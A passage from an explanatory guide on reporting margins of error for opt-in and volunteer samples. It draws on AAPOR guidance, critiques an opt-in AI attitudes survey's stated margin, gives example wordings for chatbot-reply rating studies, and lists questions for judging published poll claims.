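AAPOR requires researchers who report a margin of error for a volunteer sample to describe the model behind it, and AAPOR (2016) gives sample paragraphs for several methods. Each one states that the margin assumes the weighted results are approximately unbiased, then either links to a test of that assumption or says that none was done. According to AAPOR, such tests are rare for random samples too. AAPOR also allows researchers to report no margin, and warns that margins for volunteer samples can be too small because people who volunteer for the same reasons may be more alike than people in the population as a whole.

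Neither renaming the margin nor mixing volunteers with randomly sampled respondents solves the problem. Some opt-in polls report a "credibility interval" based on a statistical model, but AAPOR's *Understanding a “credibility interval”* (2012) cautions readers not to mistake it for a margin of sampling error. NORC (2025) gives a margin for one of its combined samples but adds that there is "no statistically agreed upon approach to variance estimation" for the volunteer part.

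Even a careful survey can overstate its precision. Anthropic (2026) asked 51,993 people from YouGov's opt-in panel about their hopes and fears for AI, with quotas for age, gender, education and ethnicity in each state. The methods appendix discloses this sampling method, the dates and the weighting. But it also calls the survey "nationally representative" and gives a "margin of sampling error" of 0.6 points, without describing a model that would justify one. The survey found that 15 percent of Americans trust AI companies to make decisions about AI. Whether that figure is accurate to within a point depends on how closely panel members' trust in AI companies matches that of similar people who never joined, which a large sample does not ensure.

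### Wording the findings

The sentences below, with invented figures, go as far as each design allows.

- **Quota team alone.** "Of 400 paid volunteers recruited to age and gender quotas, 116 flagged the reply. Other users may judge it differently, and we give no margin of error."
- **Weighted quota team.** "After weighting for AI use, we estimate that 38 percent of users would flag the reply. If, among frequent and occasional AI users alike, people who would flag it were half as likely to volunteer as those who wouldn't, the figure would be 53 percent."
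- **Two-stage design.** "Testers provoked the chatbot into giving 40 harmful replies, and 1,000 randomly chosen users rated five each. On average, 38 percent flagged the reply they saw. We did not measure how often such replies occur in ordinary use."
- **Probability panel.** "Among 800 users of the chatbot on a randomly recruited US panel, 38 percent flagged the reply, plus or minus 4 points. The cumulative response rate was 3 percent."
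- **Account-holder sample.** "We invited 500 randomly chosen account holders, and 100 answered. We then pursued 100 of the others and heard from 60. We estimate that 38 percent of account holders would flag the reply, plus or minus 10 points, if those we never reached judge like those we reached late."
- **Corrected quota sample.** "Volunteers rated 400 replies, and random users rated 40 of them. After correcting for the difference between the two groups, we estimate that the average reply would offend 38 percent of users."
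- **Random sample with oversampling.** "Of 200 randomly chosen disabled users, 70 percent flagged the reply, plus or minus 6 points. Among all users, with disabled people weighted to their true share, 12 percent did."

### Questions to ask of a published claim

1. **Did real people answer?** In October 2026, AAPOR (2026) condemned yet another organisation that had admitted to producing fake polls. A report should name whoever supplied the respondents and explain how they checked identities.
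2. **Could someone who never volunteers for surveys have ended up in the sample?** If not, the claim about users depends on a model, and the report should describe it.
3. **How many people did the researchers approach, and how many answered?** For a panel, the answer should go back to the first invitation and not just the latest survey.
4. **What is the percentage a percentage of?** It might be all users, those who finished the form, or only those who had already reported a problem.
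5. **Who chose the replies?** A figure for replies that testers worked to provoke doesn't describe what users normally see.
6. **What did raters have to decide?** Breaking a rule, offending other people and harming the rater are different things.
7. **What does the margin of error leave out?** If it shrinks as the team grows but the recruitment method stays the same, it leaves out selection bias.
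8. **How much hidden selection would overturn the finding?** A claim that fails if objectors are slightly less likely to join deserves less trust than one that survives a twofold difference.
9. **Does the headline claim more than the study does?** GLAAD's summary of its findings refers to "respondents", most of whom presumably follow an advocacy group. The headline of 404 Media's *Meta Users Feel Less Safe Since It Weakened Hateful Conduct Policy* turned them into Meta's users.
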